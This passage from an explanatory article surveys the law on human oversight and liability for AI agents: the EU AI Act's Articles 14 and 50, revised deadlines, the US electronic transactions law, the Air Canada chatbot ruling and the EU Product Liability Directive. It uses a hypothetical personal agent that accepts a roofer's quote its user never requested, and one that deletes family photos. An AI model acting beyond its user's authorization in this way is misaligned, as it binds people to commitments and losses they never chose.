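The best-known legal rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is much the same problem as habitual approval.

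Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic similarly advises policymakers to require that people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than to mandate approval of each action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but the results with its testers support it.

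The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will probably not cover most personal assistants, because managing someone's email and calendar is not on the list of high-risk uses. It could cover an assistant that an employer uses to filter job applications, and an employer who turns a general assistant into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties. The Act's duties for organizations don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

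Article 50 of the Act matters more for the roofer. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The rule arguably covers an email that an agent writes and sends in its user's name. The roofer would then know that an AI wrote the email, but would still have no say in whether to receive it.

The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of personal AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed its actions.

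### Who answers for an unrequested act

The roofer therefore has a good argument that the user accepted the quote. The user chose to run the agent and connected it to the email account, and the roofer could not have known that the acceptance was a mistake. The user can reply that they never authorized the agent to hire anyone. The model law was written when such programs mostly followed fixed instructions, so it gives little guidance on an agent that decides for itself to make or accept an offer.

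The agent can't be held liable for what it does, since it has no money and no legal standing. In a 2024 case, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions after it gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travelers. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case concerned a company's own chatbot, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a user to blame an agent they had chosen to run.

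Whether the user can then recover the loss from the developer depends on the kind of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on the market after December 9, 2026, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers the destruction of private data, so it could help someone whose defective agent deletes family photos. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an unwanted roofing contract, for which the user would have to rely on ordinary contract law and the developer's terms of service.

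An approval step makes these disputes simpler, because a user who clicked yes will find it hard to deny responsibility. But a yes given after 50 other requests is poor evidence that anyone made a decision, and it can shift the blame to a user who had little real control. When a company replaces approval with default limits and an automated check, it takes over part of the judgment that the user used to make. That is a good reason for the company to bear more of the loss when its check lets through something the user never asked for, but neither the AI Act nor the American rules on electronic contracts settle how much.
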